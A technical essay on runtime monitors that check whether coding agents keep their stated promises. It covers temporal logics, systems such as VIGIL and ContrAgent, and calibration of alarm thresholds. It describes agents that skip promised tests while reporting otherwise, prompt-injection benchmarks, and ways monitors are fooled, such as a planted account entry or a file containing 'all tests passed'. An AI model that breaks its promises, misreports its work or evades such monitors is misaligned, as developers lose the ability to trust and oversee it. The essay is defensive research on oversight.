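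Many old traces satisfy both readings and so eliminate neither, but they can still make one more likely. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) describes a robot that assigns probabilities to several LTL formulas and updates them after each demonstration or assessment by a teacher. Suppose the two readings of the test promise start out equally likely. Suppose also that a teacher who only wanted an earlier test would still happen to make no edits between the last test and the commit in 60 percent of demonstrations. After k demonstrations without such an edit,

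P(fresh-test reading) = 1 / (1 + 0.6ᵏ)

The figure is 63 percent after one demonstration and 93 percent after five. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) also combines language with demonstrations, but uses a logic for measured quantities.

The calculation works because a teacher chooses demonstrations to show what the task requires. An agent's ordinary runs aren't chosen for that purpose, so the agent may have behaved carefully in five runs only because all five tasks were easy.

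### Learning to translate from demonstrations

Demonstrations can also replace labelled formulas in training a translator, as in the work of Patel, Pavlick and Tellex. In general, the translator proposes a formula for a sentence, the training procedure checks the formula against the demonstration, and the translator becomes more likely to produce formulas that pass. People can provide demonstrations without knowing any logic.

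A formula may fit the recorded traces and still be wrong. The trace "edit, test, commit" satisfies "not commit W test", but it also satisfies "F edit" and "F commit", neither of which requires a test before the commit. Training therefore needs a way to discourage weak formulas, such as traces that should fail or a penalty for formulas that most random traces would satisfy.

Coding agents' announcements, paired with records of what the agents did next, could supply many training examples, but using them assumes that the agents kept their word. Suppose an agent writes "I'll run the tests before I commit" 100 times, always commits, and skips the tests 30 times. The correct formula fits 70 of the pairs, while "F commit" fits all 100. A translator trained on these pairs could learn that the sentence is only a promise to commit, and a monitor using it would then report that the agent kept its promise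 every time. To avoid this, people would have to find and remove the broken promises by hand, which is the check that the translator is supposed to automate.

### When habits and promises differ

Even a perfectly mined rule describes what an agent usually does, and agents often announce exceptions. An agent that normally tests before committing might write, "This only changes a comment, so I'll commit without running the tests." If it then does so, it violates the mined rule but does what it said. Conversely, an agent that edits the settings in most runs might promise to leave them alone and then edit them. A mined rule would miss the broken promise because editing the settings is normal for that agent.

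The habit may not be specific to the agent. Cho and colleagues built one automaton from the runs of four language models on a set of customer-service tasks, and it fitted each model's runs perfectly. They conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape this structure more than the model does.

Promises to leave something alone are especially hard to mine from logs. By default, Texada fills its templates with events from the log, so it considers the rule "the agent never edits a config file" only if some recorded run includes a config edit, and that run breaks the rule. The condition therefore has to come from the agent's own statement, but the developer can still use past runs to check whether the promise is realistic. If nearly every similar bug fix has needed a config edit, the developer can ask the agent about the promise before the work starts.

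## How does a monitor reach a verdict while the agent is still acting?

A developer who wants to stop an agent from committing untested code needs a verdict before the run ends. Runtime verification provides methods for this, and Bollig explains in *Runtime Verification* (2026) that they work even without a model of the system. This suits language-model agents, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do. But during the run a monitor can check only the prefix, the part of the trace that exists so far, and whether many promises are kept depends on what happens later.

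### Satisfied, violated or undecided

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, illustrate the difficulty with a rule for C++ programs: no thread (a part of a program that runs alongside others) may start before the program has finished initialising. In LTL this is "not spawn U init", which has almost the same shape as "not commit W test". Before either event occurs, "true" would be premature, since a thread may still start too early, and "false" would be a false alarm. They therefore use three verdicts. For a prefix u and a formula φ, the verdict is

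- satisfied, if every continuation of u satisfies φ,
- violated, if no continuation of u satisfies φ,
- undecided, otherwise.

The first two verdicts are permanent, because every trace that extends a longer prefix also extends the shorter one. The monitor can therefore stop as soon as it reaches either of them. No correct monitor could decide sooner, because the trace can still pass or fail while the verdict is "undecided".

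Which verdicts a monitor can reach depends on the formula. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, so every violation occurs at a definite point in the trace. For "G not config_edit", the monitor can report "violated" after one config edit, but it can't report "satisfied" while the agent is still acting, because the next action could be a config edit. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and an unfinished trace can always continue in a way that fulfils it. For "F test", the monitor can report "satisfied" after one test run, but it can't report "violated" while the agent might still run the tests.

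A monitor can neither confirm nor refute the liveness property "always eventually test", written G F test. After any finite prefix of the trace, the agent might run the tests infinitely often, which would satisfy the formula, or never run them again, which would violate it. The verdict is therefore always "undecided".

| Formula | Can a monitor report "satisfied" during the run? | Can it report "violated"? |
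|---|---|---|
| G not config_edit | no | yes |
| F test | yes | no |
| not commit W test | yes | yes |
| G F test | no | no |
| G (edit → F test) | no | no |

The last row is the promise to test after every edit. If the agent hasn't tested its latest edit, it still could, and if it has, it could still make another edit.

A monitor may be undecided temporarily or permanently. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) gives "p until q" as an example of the temporary case. After any number of p's, a q would satisfy the formula, and a moment with neither would violate it. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix "ugly" if no further events could lead to a definite verdict, and a formula monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. All safety properties are monitorable, and so are formulas such as "F test", which a finite prefix can confirm.

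Some other formulas are monitorable too. Suppose an agent must either read files forever, or only read and edit until the developer approves, where approval must eventually come. Endless reading satisfies this condition and endless editing violates it, but no finite prefix of either run is enough to reach a verdict. A monitor is still useful, because an approval after only reads and edits would show that the condition is satisfied, and a commit before approval would show that it is violated.

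Many formulas never produce a verdict. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 LTL formulas from the collection behind Dwyer and colleagues' patterns, and 43 of the monitors could only return "undecided" (a later passage in the paper says 44).

### When the run ends

These verdicts assume that the trace could continue forever, but an agent's run stops. Once it does, there are no more continuations, and every formula is either true or false under finite-trace LTL. "G not config_edit" goes from undecided to satisfied if no config edit has happened, and "F test" goes from undecided to violated if no test has run. Even "G F test" gets a verdict, which depends only on whether the last event is a test.

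A monitor can also report what the verdict would be if the run ended now. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses four verdicts: permanently satisfied, permanently violated, currently satisfied and currently violated. In the running example, "test after every edit" is currently violated after the first edit, currently satisfied after the test, and currently violated again after the second edit. The commit doesn't change that verdict, so the promise is broken when the run ends. Until then, the developer can see from "currently violated" that the agent still has to run a test.

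Researchers disagree about whether monitors should use finite-trace logic. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues for keeping the infinite-trace meaning. That makes sense for a web server, which is meant to run indefinitely. But under that meaning, a coding agent could never break the promise "I'll run the tests", however many sessions ended without a test.

Finite-trace verdicts are only as reliable as the signal that the run has ended. If the software treats every pause for a question as the end, the monitor will report promises as broken when the agent was about to keep them.

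### One monitor, event by event

One way to build a monitor is to rewrite the formula after each event, so that it states what the rest of the trace must satisfy. The method, known as formula progression, replaces each atomic proposition with true or false according to the event. Temporal operators follow rules such as these:

- G A becomes (A rewritten) and G A.
- A W B becomes (B rewritten) or ((A rewritten) and A W B).

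The program then simplifies the result. The agent has kept the promise if only "true" is left, and has broken it if only "false" is left.

Let N stand for "not commit W test", the earlier-test reading of the promise to test before committing. An edit leaves N unchanged, because there is still no test and no commit. A test turns N into true, and a commit turns it into false. The fresh-test reading is N and G (edit → N). On the opening example, the monitor keeps these formulas:

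| Event | Earlier-test reading | Fresh-test reading | "I won't touch the config files" |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | N | N and G (edit → N) | G not config_edit |
| 1: edit | N | N and G (edit → N) | G not config_edit |
| 2: test | true | G (edit → N) | G not config_edit |
| 3: edit | true | N and G (edit → N) | G not config_edit |
| 4: commit | true | **false** | G not config_edit |
| end of run | satisfied | violated | satisfied |

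The two readings diverge at event 2. The test run permanently satisfies the earlier-test reading, so the monitor can stop checking it. The fresh-test reading loses its separate N, so the agent may now commit, but it keeps the rule about later edits. Event 3 makes the "if" part of that rule true, so N comes back and the agent must again run a test before any commit. The commit at event 4 then makes N false, which makes the whole formula false.

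The fresh-test monitor always holds one of three formulas, which correspond to "needs a test", "may commit" and "broken". It is therefore an automaton with three states, which a program can build before the run starts. Bauer and colleagues give a general method for building such automata. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length, but for the 54 formulas that could give a verdict, the number of states was in the same range as the formula's length.

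Xiao and colleagues instead rewrite the formula during the run. The work per event doesn't grow with the length of the trace, but simplification can miss a violation that is already certain. Suppose an agent has promised both to commit and never to commit, which gives F commit and G not commit. No trace satisfies both, so the three-valued rule returns "violated" immediately. Simple rewriting leaves the pair unchanged after every edit and test, and produces "false" only if the agent commits. Checking for contradictions before the run would catch this case.

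### Deciding before an action

To prevent a bad commit, the software has to hold the agent's tool call until the monitor returns a verdict. Formulas about the past suit this because they refer only to the waiting call and to events that have already happened, so the verdict is always yes or no.

Past-time formulas also take little computation to evaluate. "Not edit S test" is true now if a test is happening now, or if no edit is happening now and the formula was true a moment ago. The monitor therefore needs to store only one true-or-false value. In the running example, that value is false when the agent tries to commit, so the monitor blocks the commit. If the agent runs the tests again, the value becomes true and the monitor allows the next attempt.

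How the monitor records a refused attempt can also affect its later verdicts. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) distinguishes attempts from completed effects. If a monitor for "never commit untested code" counts a refused commit as an event, its formula becomes false and stays false. Software that blocks every violation would then refuse all later commits, including properly tested ones. Resetting the monitor after each refusal is unsafe because it could erase an approval or revocation that later decisions depend on. Ferrando instead suggests a gate that checks whether the current request is permissible given what has actually happened, and a separate monitor that records attempts.

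Ferrando tried this with a scripted agent that responds to computer incidents. One monitor required approval within the last six steps and a saved checkpoint within the last three before the agent could repair anything. It also blocked reports that carried a "secret" label. A second monitor inspected the text and destination of outgoing reports. Seven scripted runs contained six unsafe requests and 28 safe ones. Either monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, while the two together stopped all six and blocked no safe request. The runs show that the mechanism works, but we can't infer from them how often real agents would get past it.

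The experiment also depended on which events counted as steps. If a monitor discards events that look irrelevant, such as reading a log, an old approval seems more recent than it is. Filtering a trace can therefore change the meaning of a rule even if it keeps every event the rule names.

### Keeping track of files and payees

First-order temporal logic has variables, as VIGIL's policy language does, and the words "for every" and "there is". In this logic, the promise to back up each file before editing it becomes

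G for every x: (edit(x) → P backup(x))

A monitor can check this by keeping a list of the files the agent has backed up and looking up each file when the agent tries to edit it. The list grows with the number of files, whereas a plain LTL monitor needs only a fixed set of states.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested first-order and simpler rules on recorded attacks, without running any agents. The attacks came from AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in material such as emails, and STAC, whose attacks build up through harmless-looking steps. The paper's five general rules required approval before risky types of action, such as deleting data or sending money. On STAC, the researchers used an existing monitor called MonPoly to read the recorded traces.

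The rules flagged 70.1 percent of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and 71.8 percent of the STAC attacks, but also 29.3 percent of harmless AgentDojo runs. A temporal rule helps only if the trace records the history it refers to. The AgentDojo traces contained no approvals, so the rule "no payment without approval" flagged every payment. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a simple keyword search would have given the same verdicts.

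A rule with a variable flagged a bank transfer only if the payee had never appeared in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, this reduced alarms on harmless banking runs from 44 to 24 percent, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. The comparison included only 25 harmless runs. Across 700 harmless runs of many models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms and added none, since it can only flag transfers that the broader rule also flags.

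The history itself can be false. The researchers planted one line that looked like an account entry, which made the monitor accept the attacker as a known payee in 94 percent of the banking runs it had flagged. They stopped this by having the monitor trust a name only if it came from the response to a lookup the agent had made. A coding agent's tests need the same precaution. A monitor that searches all output for "all tests passed" could accept a text file containing those words, so it should look for them only in the result of a test run.

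### Systems for language-model agents

Current systems differ in when they check a call and how they compute the answer. VIGIL uses a constraint solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together. It writes the trace as a list of facts, such as "event 3 is an edit" and "event 3 comes before event 4", and assumes that anything not listed did not happen. Because the trace is finite, "every event" can be expanded into a chain of conditions joined by "and", and "some earlier event" into a chain joined by "or", so the solver doesn't have to handle temporal operators.

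VIGIL's policy language has a form that fits the main part of the fresh-test reading:

until (edit, test, commit)

This forbids a commit after an edit unless a test comes in between. In the running example, it produces a condition for each edit. The condition for the edit at event 1 holds because the test at event 2 comes before the commit. The condition for the edit at event 3 fails because no test comes between that edit and the commit. The solver finds that the facts contradict this condition, and VIGIL uses this to identify the untested edit.

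Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 labelled runs, 72 of which broke a rule. It caught 69 of these (95.8 percent recall) and raised false alarms on 8 of the 80 harmless runs, so 89.6 percent of its alarms were correct. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, read the whole traces and caught 48 violations with five false alarms. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL and the judge performed almost equally well. The solver therefore seems to have an advantage on rules that connect several steps, though newer judges may have narrowed the gap.

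The false alarms came from the translation step. One rule concerned bulk changes to a calendar, but the compiled version omitted the word "bulk", so the solver correctly applied the rule it was given and flagged an agent that moved a single event.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which intervenes earlier, while the model is still writing the tool call. Its rules can require one call before another and can refer to results and stored data. For example, an agent may open a customer's order only after a successful identity check that matches the order's owner. If a solver finds that the call being written would break a rule, Agent-C goes back and has the model generate a different continuation. This requires the model's probabilities for each next token, which closed models don't provide in full. With those models, Agent-C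 has to reject the call and ask for another.

On customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, Agent-C raised conformance with the rules from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5. Conformance is perfect by design because Agent-C never lets through a call that breaks a formal rule, but it would enforce a mistranslated rule just as strictly.

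Blocking or rewriting a call doesn't help when an agent fails to do something it should. ContrAgent, built by Xiao and colleagues, handles such obligations explicitly. Each of its rules is a contract with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. For the test promise, the assumption could be that the test program is available. If it isn't, the system records a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent. During the run, ContrAgent blocks a call only if the call would make a violation permanent. At the end, it lists any outstanding obligations and prompts the agent to fulfil them. Any that remain unmet count as violations.

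Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash on customer-service procedures in seven areas, such as banking and health care.

| Supervision | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The benchmark supplies its procedures in a structured form that converts readily into contracts, so the results say little about translating loosely worded promises.

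*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but that its guarantees covered only single steps or short horizons. VIGIL and ContrAgent, which are newer than most of the work in that review, can check conditions over a whole run.

### When the rule comes from the agent

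These systems mostly check rules that people wrote or that a program extracted from people's documents. Such rules usually exist before the run and apply throughout it. An agent makes its promises partway through the run, so checking one also requires knowing when it takes effect, what it covers and when it ends.

Suppose a coding agent edits a config file (event 1) and runs the tests (event 2). It then announces, "I'll run the tests before I commit, and I won't touch the config files." After that it edits a source file (event 3) and commits (event 4). In a new request, the developer asks it to raise a timeout, and the agent edits the config file again (event 5).

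| Part of the run checked | No config edits | Earlier-test reading |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | violated at event 1 | satisfied at event 2 |
| From the announcement onwards | violated at event 5 | violated at event 4 |
| From the announcement to the new request | satisfied | violated at event 4 |

A monitor that checks the whole run misjudges both promises. It counts a config edit made before the promise as a violation, and it accepts an earlier test run as the one the agent promised. The trace therefore needs to mark when the agent made each promise, which a plain list of tool calls doesn't show.

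A monitor that starts checking at the agent's announcement may still need a record of what happened earlier. If the agent has just tested the code and hasn't edited it since, a developer who cares only that the test results are current will accept an immediate commit. To apply that standard, the monitor can track tests and edits from the beginning of the run but check only the commits made after the announcement. If the developer takes "I'll run the tests" literally and wants a new test run, the monitor should ignore the old one.

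The scope of a promise matters most when an agent works on several tasks at once. In another of Ferrando's experiments, each incident report needed approval for that incident. When the monitor lost the labels linking events to incidents, an approval for incident A let the agent send a report about incident B. To check a promise about one bug fix, the monitor similarly needs a task label on every event, or a test run for another bug could appear to fulfil the promise. The monitor also needs a rule for sub-agents. If the main agent promises to leave the config alone and then delegates the work, the sub-agent's edits should normally count as breaking the promise, although they may be in a separate log.

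A formula can specify when a promise ends. "Not config_edit W task_done" forbids config edits until the task is finished, where task_done has to be an observable event, such as the agent's final report or the developer's next request. For a promise to do something, such as "I'll run the tests", the end is also the deadline, and without one the monitor can't report the promise as broken. If the agent withdraws or revises a promise before it ends, the monitor has to record that as a separate event.

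Translating rules can also delay the monitor. VIGIL took an average of 4.4 seconds per trace, nearly all of it spent translating the rule with a language model. An operator can translate a standing rule once and reuse it, but each new promise needs its own translation, and the agent may act immediately. Xiao and colleagues found that in 97 to 99 percent of Claude 3.7's successful runs on one customer-service benchmark, at least one turn contained both a message to the user and a tool call. If such a message contains a promise, the software can hold the accompanying call until the promise has been translated. It can also let the call through and run the monitor over the recorded events a few seconds later, which would detect a broken promise but not prevent it.

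## Where should the line be drawn when a statement is a matter of degree?

The promise "I'll keep the change small" sets no numerical limit, and no single kind of event in the trace shows that the agent has broken it. Before a program can check it, somebody has to make four choices, each of which can change the verdict.

| Choice | Possible answers | A case that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | lines changed, files changed | 200 lines in one file or across 50 |
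| The limit | 30, 100 or 500 lines | a change of 60 lines |
| The time window | every moment, or only at the commit | 300 lines of debugging code that the agent deletes before committing |
| The tolerance | none, or 10 percent | 102 lines when the limit is 100 |

Google's *Small CLs*, a guide for programmers (a CL is one proposed change), treats 100 lines as usually reasonable and 1,000 as usually too large, and leaves the range in between to the reviewer. It adds that a 200-line change might be fine in one file but would usually be too large across 50. Under the guide, programmers should also include tests with their changes, so a monitor that counted test lines would penalise an agent for good practice. CodelyTV's *Visualize and optionally limit the size of your Pull Requests* describes a program that labels changes by size. In its example settings, a change of up to 100 lines counts as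 small, and a project can exclude deletions or particular files from the count. A word like "clean" has no usual measures of this kind.

### Robustness: by how much is a promise kept or broken?

Signal temporal logic (STL) extends LTL to quantities that vary over time. *Confidence over Time* (2026), which credits STL to Maler and Nickovic (2004), applies it to a language model's confidence at each step of its reasoning. STL's basic propositions are comparisons, such as "speed < 0.6", and its temporal operators can have time limits, such as "always during the next ten seconds". STL gives both a true-or-false verdict and a number called robustness, which measures how far a condition is from switching between true and false.

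| Condition | Robustness |
|---|---|
| x < c | c − x |
| x > c | x − c |
| not A | the robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always A | the smallest value of A at any moment in the window |
| eventually A | the largest value of A at any moment in the window |

"Always" takes the smallest value because, as *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) explains, it works like a long "and" along the time axis. For the condition "speed always stays below 0.6", readings of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.45 leave gaps of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.15, so the robustness is 0.1. A fourth reading of 0.7 would reduce it to −0.1. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states as a theorem that a positive value means the trace satisfies the condition and a negative value means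 it violates it. A value of exactly zero could mean either.

The monitor can record the size of the coding agent's change after each edit. Suppose the sizes are 40, 130 and 90 lines, and the limit is 100. Subtracting each size from the limit gives 60, −30 and 10. If the promise covers every moment of the run, its robustness is the lowest of these, −30, and the agent has broken it. If the promise covers only the version the agent commits, its robustness is the last, 10, and the agent has kept it. The second reading seems closer to what a developer cares about, since a reviewer doesn't have to read temporary code.

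Because "always" uses only the worst moment, a brief excess and a long one can get the same value. An average would distinguish them, but a plain average can hide a violation. With a speed limit of 0.6, readings of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.3 are below the limit by about 0.17 on average, even though the second reading exceeds it.

When a check combines measures in different units, dividing the gap between each value and its limit by that limit makes the gaps comparable. A change of 80 lines in 4 files is 20 lines below a limit of 100 and one file below a limit of 5. Lines can't be compared directly with files, but the change is 20 percent below both limits.

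Promises about time can be measured by their time robustness. *RTAMT* (2025), which presents a software tool for computing robustness during a run, describes this as the amount by which a signal would have to shift in time. If an agent promises a progress report within ten minutes and sends it after twelve, it misses the deadline by two minutes. The monitor needs timestamps to calculate this, and Kekatos and colleagues found none in the recorded agent runs they used.

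Robustness makes it easy to add a tolerance, for instance by raising an alarm only when robustness falls below −10 lines. This has the same effect as increasing the limit from 100 lines to 110. Reporting the original limit and the excess is still better, because the developer can then tell 102 lines from 900.

### Fitting the limit to past runs

A program can learn numbers from traces as well as patterns of events. In parametric STL, parameters replace the limits and time bounds in a formula (*Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data*, 2024). One family of methods computes every parameter value for which all the given traces satisfy the formula. *Learning Temporal Causal Sequence Relationships from Real-Time Time-Series* (2019) attributes the approach to Asarin and colleagues (2012).

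Suppose a coding agent announces five small changes, which come to 12, 18, 25, 31 and 47 lines. The tightest limit c that fits the template "the change never exceeds c lines" is 47. But 47 is only the largest size that happened to occur, and saying "small" didn't commit the agent to that limit. If the next change comes from the same kind of work and there are no ties, it is equally likely to take any of the six places in the size order. It therefore has a one-in-six chance of exceeding 47 lines even if the agent hasn't changed.

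The data don't support any particular looser limit either, because even a limit of 10,000 lines fits them. Only a change that the developer rejected as too large can provide an upper bound. If the developer rejected a change of 180 lines for that reason, the limit lies somewhere between 47 and 180, but the examples don't show where.

*On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) learns time limits from accepted and rejected traces. Two traces may contain the same events in the same order and differ only in the delays, as when an agent reports a failed test after two minutes in one run and after forty in another. The method turns these differences into new true-or-false propositions, discards the exact times, and gives the result to an ordinary LTL learner.

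Some methods test a fitted value by searching for behaviour that violates it. *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) points out that failing to find a violation does not guarantee that none exists.

### Other ways to choose a number

The simplest alternative is to ask the agent for a number before it starts. A limit such as "at most 60 lines in two files" leaves little to interpret, and the developer can object before any work is done. But agents are bad at predicting their own work. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had coding agents estimate how many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) they would use on a task. The correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low. Use also varied between runs. When the same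 model attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked five models to estimate the remaining amount as a range instead of a single number, and let them revise it at every turn. On software repairs that eventually succeeded, the range contained the true amount between 6.5 and 44.3 percent of the time, depending on the model. Across four kinds of task, all five models underestimated more often than they overestimated. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) reports similar trouble with durations. Models did no better than chance at judging which of two tasks would take longer when the tasks' apparent complexity was misleading.

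An agent has more control over the length of its change than over its token use, and it can aim for 60 lines because it promised 60. If it still underestimates, it will exceed many estimates it gave honestly, and these will count as violations. It therefore helps to ask the agent for a maximum it will commit to, separately from its best guess. The developer should also review this maximum, because an agent will rarely exceed a limit as high as 5,000 lines.

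Past uses of the same phrase provide another standard, but they include times when the agent broke its promise, so only changes that the developer accepted as small should count. Figures from one agent may not suit another. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that, in changes submitted on GitHub, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex varied more in the number of files and commits than Devin, Cursor and Copilot did. A limit taken from human programmers would probably be too generous for an agent. The same paper found that people's changes were larger and more variable than agents', and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents changed fewer files than people on average.

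A developer could instead show people a range of changes and ask which ones are small. People's answers will vary, and a language model's answers are a poor substitute. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measured which proportions people and models describe with words like "many". The middle half of people's uses of "many" spanned 30 percentage points, compared with 20 for the models that answer without extended reasoning. *VAQUUM* (2025) cites earlier work in which models agreed with people more on exact expressions, such as "all" or "more than half", than on vague ones.

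*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) tested how Claude Haiku 4.5 turns vague words into actions. The model had to increase the share of time a team spends on innovation by an amount described with one of ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically". The ten words produced only five typical results. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to a share of 50 percent, while "moderately" led to 45. When the prompt also gave the current share, that share affected the result far more than the word did. From a current share of 75 percent, for example, all ten words led to 80. The study covered one small model following instructions, not an agent describing its own plans, but it suggests that a fixed table converting words to numbers would often be wrong. What an agent calls a small change may likewise depend on the size of the project.

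The limit can also reflect what mistakes cost. Suppose a false alarm wastes two minutes of the developer's time, and an oversized change that slips through costs thirty. Let p be the probability that the developer would consider the change too large. An alarm then wastes 2(1 − p) minutes on average and silence costs 30p, so the monitor should raise an alarm when

p > 2 / (2 + 30) ≈ 6%

This calculation only determines when to alert the developer. It doesn't define "small", because p already depends on what the developer means by the word. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes this kind of rule alongside a simpler one, which caps the rate of false alarms and catches as many real problems as possible within that limit. The simpler rule doesn't require anyone to decide how bad each kind of mistake is.

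### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a way to enforce such a cap. It needs a score for each of n past runs in which the agent kept its promise, for example the number of lines in each change that the developer accepted as small. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, use the method for a monitor that warns when an agent is likely to fail at its task. To keep false alarms at or below a rate α, the program sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

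k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean "round up". It raises an alarm whenever a new run scores higher than that. With 19 accepted changes and α = 10 percent, k is 18. If the 18th smallest change had 85 lines, the limit is 85.

This works for the same reason as the tightest fit. If the new change is also acceptable and comes from the same kind of work, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. It exceeds the 18th old score only if it comes 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10 percent. Ties can only lower this probability. With eight past changes, k would be 9, but there is no ninth score, so the monitor can't raise any alarms at the 10 percent rate.

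The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that assigned random scores would also meet it, but would catch only about 10 percent of the broken promises. The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of past runs the developer might have collected, so a particular set can give a higher false-alarm rate. Gao uses a stricter version, which requires 95 percent confidence that the threshold keeps false alarms below the cap. For a cap of 5 percent, this requires at least 59 independent clean cases, because 59 is the smallest m for which 0.95ᵐ is below 0.05. The averaged version needs only 19. One of Gao's four tests had 23 clean cases, so the monitor set no threshold.

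If a monitor checks a run repeatedly, its threshold should be calibrated on the highest score in each run, because a 5 percent false-alarm rate at each of ten independent steps gives about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one false alarm. Huang and colleagues use the highest score, as does *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) for robots. SAFE, a 2025 method for robots by Gu and colleagues, instead varies the threshold over the run. That could suit a growing code change, since 80 lines is more of a warning after two edits than after twenty.

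Different kinds of promise need separate calibration. *GridAnchor* (2026) checks messages between AI agents that manage energy systems. It sorts the claims in those messages into six classes because the scores follow a different pattern in each. A developer would similarly need separate sets of past cases to calibrate checks for "a small change" and "a quick fix".

The scores also have to be fine-grained enough to put the threshold where it is needed. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) had language models rate how likely emails were to be phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10. With a target of 1 percent false alarms, an ordinary threshold for Claude produced 4.0 percent, and conformal calibration reduced this to 0.8 percent. The share of phishing emails caught fell from 93.8 to 87.5 percent. For GPT-4o it fell from 88.7 to 56.4 percent,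 because the only available threshold that met the target was much too strict. A model judge that rates how small a change is on a scale of 1 to 10 could have the same problem, which counting lines would avoid.

### What happens when behaviour shifts

The calculation assumes that old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This assumption fails if a new version of the model writes longer code, if the work moves from bug fixes to new features, or if the agent starts to call larger changes small. For such cases, Bista and colleagues give an upper bound of α + ε on the false-alarm rate, where ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the distributions of old and new clean cases assign to the same event. If α is 10 percent and ε is 15 percent, the rate could reach 25 percent, but a developer rarely knows ε.

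Gao tested monitors that read a language model's internal activity to predict whether an agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. On the AgentDojo benchmark, thresholds intended to give false alarms in at most 10 percent of cases gave them in 18.7 and 20.0 percent. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate of 18.7 percent or more would have been less than 0.2 percent. Each case covered ten attempts at a task, so these are not rates for single runs.

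Huang and colleagues stayed closer to the 10 percent target. Average false-alarm rates were 7.2 to 9.1 percent for web browsing and 10.8 to 13.1 percent for customer service, depending on how far ahead the monitor predicted. Their test runs involved tasks that also occurred in the training data, which makes a large shift less likely. For robots, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges that the guarantee holds only approximately when the tasks are new.

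A monitor can adjust its threshold so that the alarm rate returns to the target after a shift. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that this also makes the monitor accept slow, harmful changes. Suppose an agent's "small" changes grow by a few lines every week. The threshold rises with them, and the alarm rate stays at 10 percent even when the changes reach 500 lines. A fixed upper limit would catch this, and so would a person reviewing a sample of changes from time to time.

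### How many alarms are right?

Even a monitor with the intended error rates can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 checkable statements and breaks 50. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the broken ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest will raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Kept | 95 | 855 | 950 |
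| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms are right, or about 32 percent. Kept promises are so much more common that a tenth of them outnumber nearly all the broken ones. In general, if b is the share of statements that are broken, r the share of those that the monitor catches and f its false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are right = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

Catching every broken statement would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 34 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 percent would raise it to 83 percent. The original monitor is much more reliable when it doesn't flag a statement, since only 5 of those 860 statements are broken. If the agent broke only 10 statements in 1,000, about 8 percent of the monitor's alarms would be correct.

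The same effect appears in Bista and colleagues' results for BERT, an older language model that they trained to detect phishing. When about half of the test emails were phishing, 99 percent of the alarms raised with an ordinary threshold were correct. When the researchers reduced the share of phishing emails to a more realistic 2 percent, 71 percent of the alarms were correct. Conformal calibration raised this to 78 percent by cutting false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails.

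Agent benchmarks can therefore overstate how well a monitor will work for a developer. On the customer-service benchmark, Huang and colleagues' monitor caught 93 percent of failed runs and flagged about 12 percent of successful ones, averaged over its settings. A third of the runs failed, so about four in five alarms were correct. If only 5 percent of runs had failed and the error rates were the same, fewer than one in three alarms would have been correct.

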